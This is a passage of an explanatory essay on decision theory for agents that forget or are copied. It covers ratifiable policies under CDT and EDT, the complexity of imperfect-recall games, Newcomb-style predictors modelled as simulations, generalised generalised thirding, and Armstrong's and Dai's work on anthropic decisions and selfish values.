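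The shortfall has no upper limit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a player who chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Two lefts pay 1, two rights pay more, and a mixture pays nothing. If she expects to go left at the other choice, she should go left at this one, so she gets 1 even if two rights would pay a million.

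Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a policy that is best ex ante is always ratifiable under EDT with double halving, and that any policy ratifiable in that way is also ratifiable under CDT with thirding. The converse of each claim is false. So UDT adds a way of choosing among the policies that are ratifiable under suitable first-person beliefs.

An agent can't always choose correctly between ratifiable policies by comparing how well off it now expects to be under each. Suppose a buyer waits at both of the original exits and offers the driver 1.4 to end his trip there. Evaluated at the bar, accepting is worth 1.4, while refusing and then continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3, so he should plan to accept. Both policies are ratifiable. But a thirder at an exit values his trip at 1.6 under the policy of refusing and at 1.4 under the policy of accepting. If he picks the ratifiable policy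 with the higher present value, he will refuse.

### How hard the best policy is to find

Computer scientists have become interested in forgetful agents because software can be forgetful by design. A program may have to delete private data or may run on many devices that can't communicate. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, used the slope identity to find out how much computation such an agent needs.

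They proved that the policies ratifiable under CDT with thirding are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the ex ante utility, where utility has no upward slope in any permitted direction. An agent can therefore look for a ratifiable policy by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing its policy slightly in the direction that raises utility fastest. Finding the best policy can be much harder. If the agent forgets nothing, a computer can find it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent can forget, the problem is NP-hard, even with only one observation to plan for. No method then solves every such problem in polynomial time, if the usual conjectures about computation are right.

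The 2024 paper completes much of the picture for a single agent:

| Task | With a very small margin of error | With a coarser margin |
|---|---|---|
| Find a policy ratifiable under CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a policy ratifiable under EDT with double halving, with a limited number of actions per observation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Decide whether any policy reaches a given ex ante utility | NP-complete | NP-complete |

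CLS and PLS are classes of problems that one can solve by making local improvements until none remains, though this may take a very long time. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Every problem in CLS is also in PLS, and computer scientists believe that PLS contains harder ones. If the number of actions per observation is unlimited, finding a policy for EDT is hard even with the coarser margin.

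Selecting among ratifiable policies is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether any ratifiable policy, under either combination, reaches a given ex ante utility. An agent can often find a ratifiable policy with fairly little computation, but it may have no practical way to tell whether a much better one exists.

With several players, there may be no best policies. In one example from the 2024 paper, a footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the side. If she always chooses the same side, the goalkeeper will go there. If she and the goalkeeper both choose evenly at random, she would do better by always choosing the same side. No pair of policies is stable when each player can revise a whole policy.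 But Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game has a stable set of policies if players revise only one choice at a time, as followers of CDT do. Here, choosing evenly at random is stable in that sense, because the footballer gains nothing by changing just one of her two choices.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether such results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results give such an agent a reason to search for a policy using CDT with thirding, but they don't guarantee how good that policy will be. The agent could run the search from many different starting policies, then use its prior to choose the result with the highest ex ante utility.

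## Deriving the best policy when a predictor is involved

An agent that follows CDT with thirding approves of the best policy when everything that depends on the policy is an exact copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor need not be a copy of the agent, and a CDT agent that is sure the boxes in front of it are real takes both. But if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent, the agent has reason to doubt that its boxes are real.

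### The agent that may be the prediction

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Scott Aaronson (2005) defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argued that a predictor can't get this choice right without being able to predict everything else about you, because you could base the choice on anything. For example, you might count the letters in the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar you remember, and take one box because the total is odd. Aaronson concluded that a predictor that is never wrong must run a simulation detailed enough to be another you, so you can't tell whether you are the person with the boxes or the simulation. According to FQxI's *Outside the Box*, the computer scientist Radford Neal independently proposed the same answer.

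Suppose you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are the real chooser, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. Any credence above 1/1,001 in being the simulation would be enough. The slope identity also holds here: there are two positions, and 2 × $499,500 is $999,000, the ex ante gap between one-boxing and two-boxing.

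Cooper and colleagues model a less accurate predictor, one that is right 75% of the time, by supposing that it tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent then has the same problem as Sleeping Beauty, since it makes one choice after heads and two after tails.

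| Position | Credence under thirding | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Real chooser, after heads | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Real chooser, after tails | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Simulation, after tails | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

One-boxing now has an advantage of about $332,667. Multiplying this by the expected number of positions, 1.5, gives $499,000. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, so the difference is also $499,000.

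A double halver has a credence of only 1/4 in being the simulation, but still takes one box because the prize is large. With a smaller prize, the two rules can lead to different choices. If the opaque box could hold $2,500, one-boxing would still be the better policy ex ante, and a thirder following CDT would choose it, but a halver following CDT would take both boxes.

### Paying Omega after tails

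The same idea can lead a follower of CDT to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you, shows the simulation a coin that has landed tails, and asks it for $100. Anyone who sees tails and hears the request is either a real person after tails or a simulation after heads. There is one such position in each world, so you give each a credence of 1/2. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real person $10,000. If you are real, it costs $100. Paying is therefore worth

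0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

which is exactly its ex ante value.

The ex ante value is the same if Omega runs the simulation before the toss, however the coin then lands. There are now three possible positions, each with a credence of 1/3, and paying has no effect in one of them, the simulation before tails. Paying therefore seems to be worth $3,300. The expected number of positions is 1.5, so the ex ante value is again 1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950.

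This agent has updated on everything it has seen, and it pays because its choice may cause the $10,000 prize. But the derivation requires the agent to doubt that the coin it saw is real. It updates only on seeming to see tails, not on the coin having landed tails, and it can seem to see tails after heads too. If the agent is the simulation, Omega's statement about the coin is false, although in Nesov's story you know Omega is honest. Omega could avoid the lie by saying "either the coin landed tails or I am simulating you", but that changes the story. An agent that sees $1 million in a transparent box would likewise have to doubt that the money is there.

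A simulated agent must also care about the real one's money. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing by causing the real agent's box to be full. Its choice then depends only on the case where it is real, and CDT goes back to taking both boxes and refusing Omega. Aaronson acknowledged this assumption when he told a commenter that even if you are in a simulated world, your goal is still to maximise what the real you earns. An agent that wants the money to build a real hospital would have this goal anyway, but a selfish agent might not.

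### Predictors that run no copies

Several of Aaronson's readers doubted that a predictor needs a full copy of a person's brain. One suggested that the predictor might have to simulate only a small part of it. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether each person knew it and accepted it.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the forecast anyway. If behavior alone determines what counts as you, then a forecast certain to match your choice is as good as a copy. Unlike an agent that follows TDT or FDT, an agent that does this controls either the forecast or the act, not both, and doesn't know which.

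To find out how far the idea extends, they call each part of the world that depends on the agent a dependant. They describe it by a dependence function, which gives its behaviour for each policy the agent might have. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent takes the first with probability p. An exact copy of the agent has the dependence function F(p) = p. The 75% predictor has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, and a predictor that ignored the agent would have a constant function. The same function can describe a dependence whether or not it is causal.

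A predictor can produce some dependence functions exactly by sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times, N, and responding to the results, perhaps partly at random. If the agent takes the first of its two actions with probability p, a particular sequence of samples in which that action appears k times has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. For these functions, the dependant's probability of each action must therefore be a sum of such terms with nonnegative coefficients. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues prove that every function of this form has a simulation model.

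For example, 0.25 + 0.5p equals 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). The second expression describes a predictor that always runs one simulation and fills the box with probability 75% if the simulation takes one box and 25% if it takes both. The agent's credence in being the simulation is now 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the advantage of one-boxing is $249,500. Multiplying by the two positions gives the same ex ante gap as before, $499,000. Both models describe the same predictor behaviour and support the same choice, but the agent's credence that it is the simulation differs between them.

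No such model exists for F(p) = 4p(1 − p). This predictor always fills a box if the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, and never fills it if the agent is certain to take one particular action. Suppose it worked from N samples. If the agent never takes the first action, all the samples show the second, and the predictor must leave the box empty. An agent that tosses a fair coin produces the same samples with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the predictor would sometimes leave that agent's box empty too.

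### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to cooperate by staying silent or to defect by testifying against the other. Theodora will make her choice on two awakenings, with a drug that stops her remembering the first. Dorothea is selfish, and her payoffs are as follows:

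| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does. But the twins think alike, so Dorothea's policy is evidence about Theodora's. In the first version of the case, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

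F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when p is 0 to 5/6 when p is 1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with probability F(p)², so Dorothea's ex ante utility is

2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her on each awakening. With probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of the simulations do, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under thirding, Dorothea has credence 1/7 that she is real and 6/7 that she is a simulation.

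If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This benefits the real Dorothea by 3, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has a probability of F(p). For a simulation, cooperating is therefore worth

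2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 = 4p(1 − p)F(p),

and its overall advantage is

6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

Multiplied by the seven positions, this is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, the slope of the ex ante utility. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Probability of cooperating | Why she sees no gain in deviating | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other simulations never disagree, so cooperating only has a cost | 2.083 |
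| About 0.36 | The cost and the benefit cancel out | 1.677 |
| About 0.88 | The cost and the benefit cancel out | 2.193 |

The simulation model recovers the best policy, which is to cooperate with probability 0.88. But cooperating with probability 0.36 is also ratifiable in this model, and it is the worst policy available. As with the absent-minded driver, the agent needs the ex ante view to choose between ratifiable policies. Cooperating for certain isn't ratifiable, because if the other simulations always cooperate, one defection can't change the majority.

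### Approximating the predictor

In the second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with that same probability, so she cooperates on each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is to choose cooperation every time. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's probability exactly as a function of p, because the square root is not a polynomial.

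Theodora could get closer to it by running N simulations on each awakening, finding the proportion that cooperate, and applying F to that proportion instead of to p. Cooper and colleagues prove that a large enough N approximates any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes, and that the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original as N grows. For large N in this example, the only ratifiable policy is to cooperate every time.

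Oddly, with 1,000 simulations on each awakening, Dorothea's credence that she is herself rather than a simulation is 1/2,001, and it approaches zero as the approximation improves. Approximation can also support bad policies. The approximating functions could have ripples that become smaller and more frequent as N grows. The slope is zero at every crest and trough, so in some problems well-placed ripples can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. If there is a single best policy, some ratifiable policies approach it whichever approximations one chooses.

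Ratifiability depends only on the slope of the ex ante utility at the agent's current policy, so a simulation model only has to match the dependence function's value and slope at that policy. Cooper and colleagues show that such a local model exists exactly when the function is differentiable there, meaning that it has a well-defined slope in every direction. If Dorothea expects to cooperate every time, one simulation on each awakening is enough, and her credence in being herself is 1/3. She might need a different model for another policy. She has to treat her policy as evidence about the number of simulations, not as a cause of it.

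A predictor that can read the agent's source code could apparently calculate p directly, without samples. Cooper and colleagues considered a model in which the dependence function is applied directly to a simulated agent's new choice, as if that choice were the agent's whole policy. In one of their examples, the best policy is then not ratifiable, because the agent is evaluating a jump to a completely different policy, and the slope at its present policy is little help in predicting the effect of that jump.

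### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues also give a method that needs no simulations. It weights each position by how strongly that position responds to the agent's policy. The method is called generalised generalised thirding (GGT) because writers in this area sometimes call thirding beyond Sleeping Beauty "generalised thirding".

For two actions, the agent gives each dependant a weight, ρ, and an influence. The influence is how much more likely the dependant is to take the first action if the agent, supposing itself to be in that position, chooses the first action instead of the second. The two numbers must satisfy

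ρ × influence = F′(p),

where F′(p) is the slope of the dependence function at the agent's current policy. The influence can be negative, for a dependant that tends to do the opposite. The weight must be large enough for the dependant's chance of acting to stay between 0 and 1 whichever action the agent chooses. For an exact copy, the slope is 1, so the agent can set both numbers to 1 and GGT reduces to thirding.

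If r(h) is again the probability of reaching position h, the agent's credence in being there is

ρ(h) × r(h) / Σ ρ(h) × r(h),

where the sum runs over all positions.

This works for the same reason that thirding works for exact copies. The only change is that each position's contribution to the slope of the ex ante utility is multiplied by F′(p), the rate at which the dependant at that position responds to a change in p. Since F′(p) is weight times influence, the slope equals the total weight, Σ ρ(h) × r(h), times the advantage a CDT follower calculates with these credences.

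The result holds for any finite number of actions (Theorem 4 of the paper). If every dependence function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GGT exactly when the ex ante utility has no upward slope in any permitted direction. Every policy that is best ex ante meets this condition.

For the medicated Dorothea, Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for each of Theodora's awakenings. Her credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. The other sets of beliefs for this case give the same verdict:

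| Method | Credence in being herself | Advantage of cooperating | Total weight | Slope of ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation for each decision, if she expects to cooperate | 1/3 | 4/15 | 3 | 0.8 |
| GGT with weights 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 simulations on each awakening | 1/2,001 | About 0.0004 | 2,001 | About 0.8 |

If the agent has to plan for several observations, it can apply GGT to each in turn while holding the rest of its policy fixed. This may require it to give some credence to being in a position where it observes something different from what it actually sees. Suppose twin sisters face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, one wearing red shoes and the other blue. If the twin in red is certain which twin she is, she should defect according to CDT. She can only recover the cooperative policy by giving some credence to being her sister, even though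 she can see her own shoes.

### Where no beliefs will do

Theorem 4 requires smooth dependence. The paper's Theorem 5 shows that without smooth dependence, no belief-forming rule that meets two mild conditions always makes the best policy ratifiable under CDT.

The rule must be faithful. This means that if an exact copy of the agent has a positive probability of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy. The agent also believes that, if it is the copy, choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take that action.

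The rule also must not be fanciful, meaning it must not give credence to a position the agent has no chance of reaching under its current policy. GGT meets both conditions.

In the proof's example, a perfect predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if and only if the agent had any chance of drinking it today. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, since any agent that might drink has poisoned wine. The dependence function jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p rises above zero, so it has no slope at p = 0.

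Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is in the predictor's position, nothing it does matters, because nobody will drink the wine. If it is in its own position, the wine is safe, and a non-fanciful agent must believe so, which makes drinking seem to gain it 1. A faithful agent gives some credence to being in its own position, so it prefers to drink, and the best policy is not ratifiable.

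A fanciful agent could abstain by believing that the wine might be poisoned, even though its own policy rules this out. With these payoffs, its credence that the wine is poisoned would have to be above 1/101. If the poison caused only a mild headache, worth −0.1, the best policy would still be never to drink, but the agent would need a credence above 10/11, and no credence short of certainty is high enough for every poison.

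Cooper and colleagues also show that allowing fanciful beliefs doesn't solve the general problem. They consider a copy that rounds the agent's probability down to the nearest multiple of a small fraction. If a rule always permitted the best policy in such cases, it would also, in some cases, permit every policy that leaves the choice to chance.

How serious this problem is depends on whether anything could behave like the wine predictor, which must distinguish a zero chance of drinking from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Suppose the predictor instead ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them. The chance of poisoning would then vary smoothly with the chance of drinking. The best policy would be to drink about once in 200,000 occasions, and it would be ratifiable.

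The results also rely on the assumption that the agent and its dependants randomise independently once their policies are fixed. Suppose a box costs $1, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. An agent that tosses its own coin can choose the right box half the time and make 50 cents on average. But if its coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, it will always pay for an empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. An agent that expects to take neither box believes that each has an even chance of holding $3, so it wants to buy one, and the best policy is again not ratifiable.

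### Whether the weights are beliefs

Cooper and colleagues require throughout that an agent's beliefs about where it is do not depend on its utilities. Otherwise, recovering the best policy would often be too easy, because an agent could work out which policy is best and then adopt whatever credences made CDT recommend it. For example, it might believe that it was probably in a simulation when the prize in the opaque box was large, but be sure that it was real when the prize was small. That would be wishful thinking, because the size of a prize is no evidence about where one is. GGT meets the requirement, since its weights depend on the dependence functions and the agent's policy but not on the agent's utilities.

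It is still doubtful that the weights express beliefs. If the predictor runs simulations, it runs a definite number of them, and an agent's credence in being one of them can be reasonable or unreasonable. But GGT fixes only the product of weight and influence, so raising a weight and lowering the influence to match changes the agent's credences without changing its choices. In the first version of the twins' case, at the best policy, Dorothea could give herself any weight of at least 1 and give Theodora any weight of at least about 0.45. She could therefore have any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in being herself, and no evidence could show which credence was right.

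The weight can differ from the number of simulations that would reproduce the dependant's behaviour, so counting simulations doesn't settle the matter. Cooper and colleagues give a smooth dependence function for which a weight of 2 is allowed at a particular policy, although no model that runs two or fewer simulations on average matches the function there.

A defender of the method could reply that people already disagree about how to divide credence among copies, and that we can judge a rule for doing so by how well it guides choice. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes judging rules for belief this way, and its objection is stronger here, where the credences have no other support.

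The agent also can't find suitable weights until it knows how each dependant would respond to a small change in its policy. An agent that knows the dependence functions well enough to apply GGT at every policy already knows enough to find the best policy directly, given enough computing time.

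## What remains of anticipation and self-interest

Dorothea's credence in being herself may help her confirm a good policy, but it isn't obviously evidence about her future. Ordinary anticipation raises a similar doubt, because if the best policy depends only on the prior and the agent's values, the agent can choose well without asking what it will experience next. Yet people care a great deal about what they will experience next, and much of what they want for themselves depends on it.

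### Three views of anticipation

On one view, anticipation may predict experience but should not guide choice. Dai's copy-and-torture case supports this view, since copy A correctly foresees torture, but Dai thought it should press the button anyway. In a comment under *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he described anticipation and the sense of continuing through time as evolutionary adaptations that will become harmful once people can copy and merge minds. He had tried to make probabilities of future experience work for agents that can be copied and merged, but had given up.

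Dai also connected anticipation to self-locating belief. Suppose the absent-minded driver, after making his decision, sees a sign that tells him which exit he is at, and then forgets it. His probability of reading "first exit" should equal his present credence in being at the first exit. An agent without credences about where it is therefore has no anticipations either. A UDT agent doesn't need such credences or anticipations to choose, though Dai suggested that it might run a separate calculation to produce the feeling of anticipation.

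A second view treats anticipation as a disguised measure of caring. Stuart Armstrong's chocolate-bar test from 2011 measures it by what a person would give up for a future self. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considered a similar idea about possible worlds. He listed four things that the probability of a world might be:

- a belief about whether that world is the only real one;
- a belief about whether one is in that world, if all possible worlds are real;
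- the degree to which that world is real;
- how much one cares about that world, if all of them are real.

Dai mainly complained that the numbers seem arbitrary under all four interpretations. A prior should express complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. For instance, a prior could give more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one language. Dai leaned towards the last interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

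The mathematics permits this interpretation because a probability affects a choice only when multiplied by a utility. A world with a weight of 1/2 and a utility of 10 contributes as much to a policy's value as one with a weight of 1/4 and a utility of 20. If the weights are values, an agent that sees tails and sets the weight of heads to zero has stopped caring what happens after heads. The argument for paying Omega assumed that the agent's values stayed the same after the toss, which isn't true of this agent. To defend refusing to pay, it would have to argue that its values were right to change.

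One commenter objected that, if probabilities are a matter of caring, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. The reply was that people don't care this way, and that adopting such a prior would be like changing one's utility function to give everything infinite utility. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real would probably not spend all her money on lottery tickets, which suggests that she already cares more about worlds with simple laws. The commenter agreed this was a good point, but remembered wishing hard for things when young and then failing.

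That memory suggests a third view, that there is a fact about what a person will experience and UDT leaves it out. Yudkowsky was drawn to this view. In the discussion of his essay, he imagined resolving to care only about future selves who win the lottery, then waking up to a losing ticket and wondering what had gone wrong. He thought some rule must govern what he sees next, whatever he cares about, but he didn't claim to know it.

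Suppose a machine replaces a person with three copies, shows red to one and green to the other two, and then repeats the process on each copy. Ten rounds produce 59,049 people, who between them remember 1,024 different sequences of colours. The average memory is two-thirds green if each person counts equally, and half green if each different sequence counts once. An outside observer could know all these numbers and still not know which frequency the original person should have expected. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves a question unanswered, but someone who thinks anticipation measures caring can reply that no fact is missing.

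### What a ticket is worth to Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what Sleeping Beauty should do without giving her any credence about which day it is. He uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, her values, and the fact that she will make the same decision each time she wakes. He describes his anthropic decision theory (ADT) as a version of UDT for such problems.

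Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket for x pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she considers which policy she wants her later selves to follow. If she adds up the profits from all her wakings, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she instead cares about the average profit per waking, the two purchases after tails count as one, and buying is worth

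1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x.

She should then buy only below 1/2.

The higher price is the one a thirder who follows CDT would accept, and the lower is the one a halfer who follows CDT would accept. But both versions of Beauty agree that the coin is fair, and they use the same method. They disagree only about whether making the same profit twice is twice as good. If the money goes to a cause she supports, adding the two profits seems right. If she thinks of the wakings as two people and wants people to do well on average, a second person with the same profit doesn't change the average.

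Beauty may also care about people outside the experiment. Suppose she wants to maximise average wellbeing in a population that includes n other people. Her highest acceptable price is then

(2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n).

This is 1/2 if there is nobody else, 4/7 if there is one other person, and close to 2/3 if there are many. The formula also gives the credence in tails under the Self-Sampling Assumption when the reference class contains n other members, such as her final awakening on Wednesday. On Armstrong's approach, the choice of reference class becomes a choice about whom to care about. That choice is still somewhat arbitrary, but average utilitarians already have the problem that their decisions depend on which population they count.

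Selfishness is harder to define than concern for others. In another version of the problem, there is no Beauty on Sunday. After heads, a machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. After tails, it creates both. The two are identical except for their names. A selfish Beauty doesn't care about Snow White's profits when both exist, but she has to decide how to value the world in which only Snow White exists:

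| World | Probability | Counts only Sleeping Beauty | After heads, counts whoever exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Buys at prices below | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Armstrong calls the first kind of selfishness physical, because the agent cares about a particular body, and the second psychological, because the agent cares about a person with the same mind. Both sound like reasonable ways of caring only about oneself, but they lead to different prices.

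These results depend on assumptions as well as arithmetic. In the ordinary problem, Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit her later selves on Sunday. When nobody exists beforehand, he assumes that problems with the same agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities should be decided the same way, whatever their history. DiGiovanni would reject this assumption, since he denies that an earlier self who never existed has any authority. For selfish agents, Armstrong also assumes that they should make the same choice in two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities. He acknowledges that a follower of CDT could object, because this treats the copies' decisions as a single decision.

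Experiences can replace money in the test. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, has Beauty choose at each waking between two gambles. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her the chocolate with probability p, using a fresh random number each time. If two identical chocolates that she will forget are twice as good as one, the gambles are equally good at p = 1/3. If all that matters is having the experience at least once, they are equally good when

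p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2 = 1/2,

which gives a p of about 0.382. Someone with a view between these two would choose a number in between.

If the generator instead drew a single number and used it for both wakings, a Beauty who cared only about having the chocolate at least once would be indifferent at p = 1/2. This changes neither the coin nor the number of wakings, so it is hard to interpret p as her degree of belief in heads. Matolcsi therefore doesn't side with SIA or SSA, and asks what the exact bet is. But he still uses probabilities for things like rain, and he thinks that someone who believes there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room is making a mistake, not expressing a harmless preference.

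### Winning a lottery by copying oneself

*The Anthropic Trilemma* describes an apparent way to use computing power to win a lottery. You are a conscious computer program with a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You suspend yourself before the draw. If the ticket wins, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds so that they see the winning screen, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, you wake up as usual.

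If each copy counts equally, winning has a weight of one-billionth times a trillion, or 1,000, while losing has a weight of about 1. You should then be 99.9% confident of seeing yourself win. After ten seconds, the copies merge into one winner with the money, and you seem to have improved your luck by running some extra programs.

Yudkowsky discussed five responses and was satisfied with none:

- You could accept that copying lets you steer your own future, although nobody else could ever detect it.
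- You could expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, as Nick Bostrom suggested. But someone who sees a win at five seconds is almost certain to remember it at fifteen, so a 99.9% chance of the first should imply about a 99.9% chance of the second.
- You could deny that any future person is you in a sense that matters to anticipation. You would then have no more reason to expect your own experiences than a stranger's.
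- You could deny that extra copies add weight. In a large enough universe, however, random matter will somewhere form a brain with any given experience, and this response makes it hard to discount such brains. The trick may also work again if each copy sees a slightly different scene and forgets the difference before the merging.
- You could look for a rule like the one in quantum mechanics, where splitting divides a fixed total weight among the branches and merging adds the parts together again. But nobody has shown how such a rule would apply to computers, which can simply run more copies.

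A UDT agent can decide whether to pay for the copying without choosing among these responses. Under the prior, the chance that anyone ends up with the prize is one in a billion with or without the copies. If you value only what the final person can do with the money, the copying is worthless. If you also value each copy's ten seconds of joy and add them up, the copying produces an expected 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, and you might reasonably pay for that.

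A ticket like Beauty's helps explain why the other answers are tempting. Suppose that everyone who wakes can, before looking at the screen, buy a ticket that pays $1 if the lottery ticket won. If each copy's profit goes into a common fund, buying is a good policy at any price up to about 99.9 cents. If the merged person keeps only one copy's balance, it is a good policy only up to a billionth of a dollar. These prices correspond to Bostrom's two expectations, but they don't contradict each other, because they apply to different ways of handling the money.

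Someone who thinks anticipation shouldn't guide choice can stop there. Someone who thinks anticipation measures caring can also stop there, once she has said how much each copy matters. Yudkowsky's question about what he will see remains open, because the agent makes the same decision whichever response is correct.

Dai didn't think switching to UDT would solve the problem for people, because they express many of their preferences in terms of what they anticipate. He asked what you should do if someone is going to torture you in an hour. You could make 999 copies of yourself who won't suffer, which might reduce your anticipation of torture to one in a thousand, but there would be just as much torture as before. Making the copies doesn't help if you want to minimise total suffering, but it does if you want your future selves to fare well on average. If you just want the torture not to happen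 to you, you can't apply UDT until you explain what you mean by that.

Dai thought one promising approach was to settle such ambiguities by choosing whichever preference would be most successful in evolution. But success depends on which worlds one looks at, and strange preferences would prosper in a strange enough selection of worlds. When someone asked him about the puzzle twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress.

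### Two copies who could rob each other

UDT's utility function assigns a number to the history of a whole world. A complete history doesn't mark one inhabitant as "me", just as Lewis's gods could have a complete account of their world without knowing which god each of them was. An agent with indexical values must therefore translate "I want to be well off" into a wish about a person it can describe. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries.

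Suppose a machine copies a woman and puts the copies in rooms 1 and 2. Each copy knows its room number, has $100, and can press a button that takes $60 from the other. The thief receives only $40 because the transfer destroys the rest. What they do depends on how they express the original woman's wish to be well off:

| What each copy wants | What they do | Final wealth in room 1 | Final wealth in room 2 |
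|---|---|---|---|
| "I should be rich", treating the other's choice as fixed | Both rob | $80 | $80 |
| "Everyone who remembers my life before the copying should be rich" | Neither robs | $100 | $100 |
| "The copy in room 1 should be rich" | Only copy 1 robs | $140 | $40 |

The last wish is peculiar because copy 2 shares it and so lets copy 1 rob her. But it is a valid utility function over worlds, and the original woman could have written it down before the copying. If she instead describes herself by her memories, the description fits both copies, so her selfishness becomes concern for both.

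The copies might avoid the robberies even if each wants only her own room's occupant to be rich. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents might jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will make the same choice" is self-confirming, because if both copies believe it, each compares $100 for refraining with $80 for robbing and leaves the button alone. If they instead believed "We will make opposite choices", each would compare $140 for robbing with $40 for refraining, and both would rob, so that linking is not self-confirming. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

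This doesn't help when only one copy can act. In a case from the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, one of two copies chooses between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist who might become either copy wants the chooser to give two units to the other, because that is worth 1 to her on average, compared with 1/2 for the alternative. After the copying, a chooser who is still an egoist takes the single unit. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before the copying.

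### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, like AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the reward it receives. It could have a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

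The agent that values its perceptions and the one whose concern narrows would both refuse to pay Omega after tails, and both could have wanted beforehand to make themselves pay. The agent with a fixed description can avoid this conflict, but Dai pointed out that people aren't born with a detailed description of themselves. Perhaps people start with one of the other designs and later switch to the fixed description.

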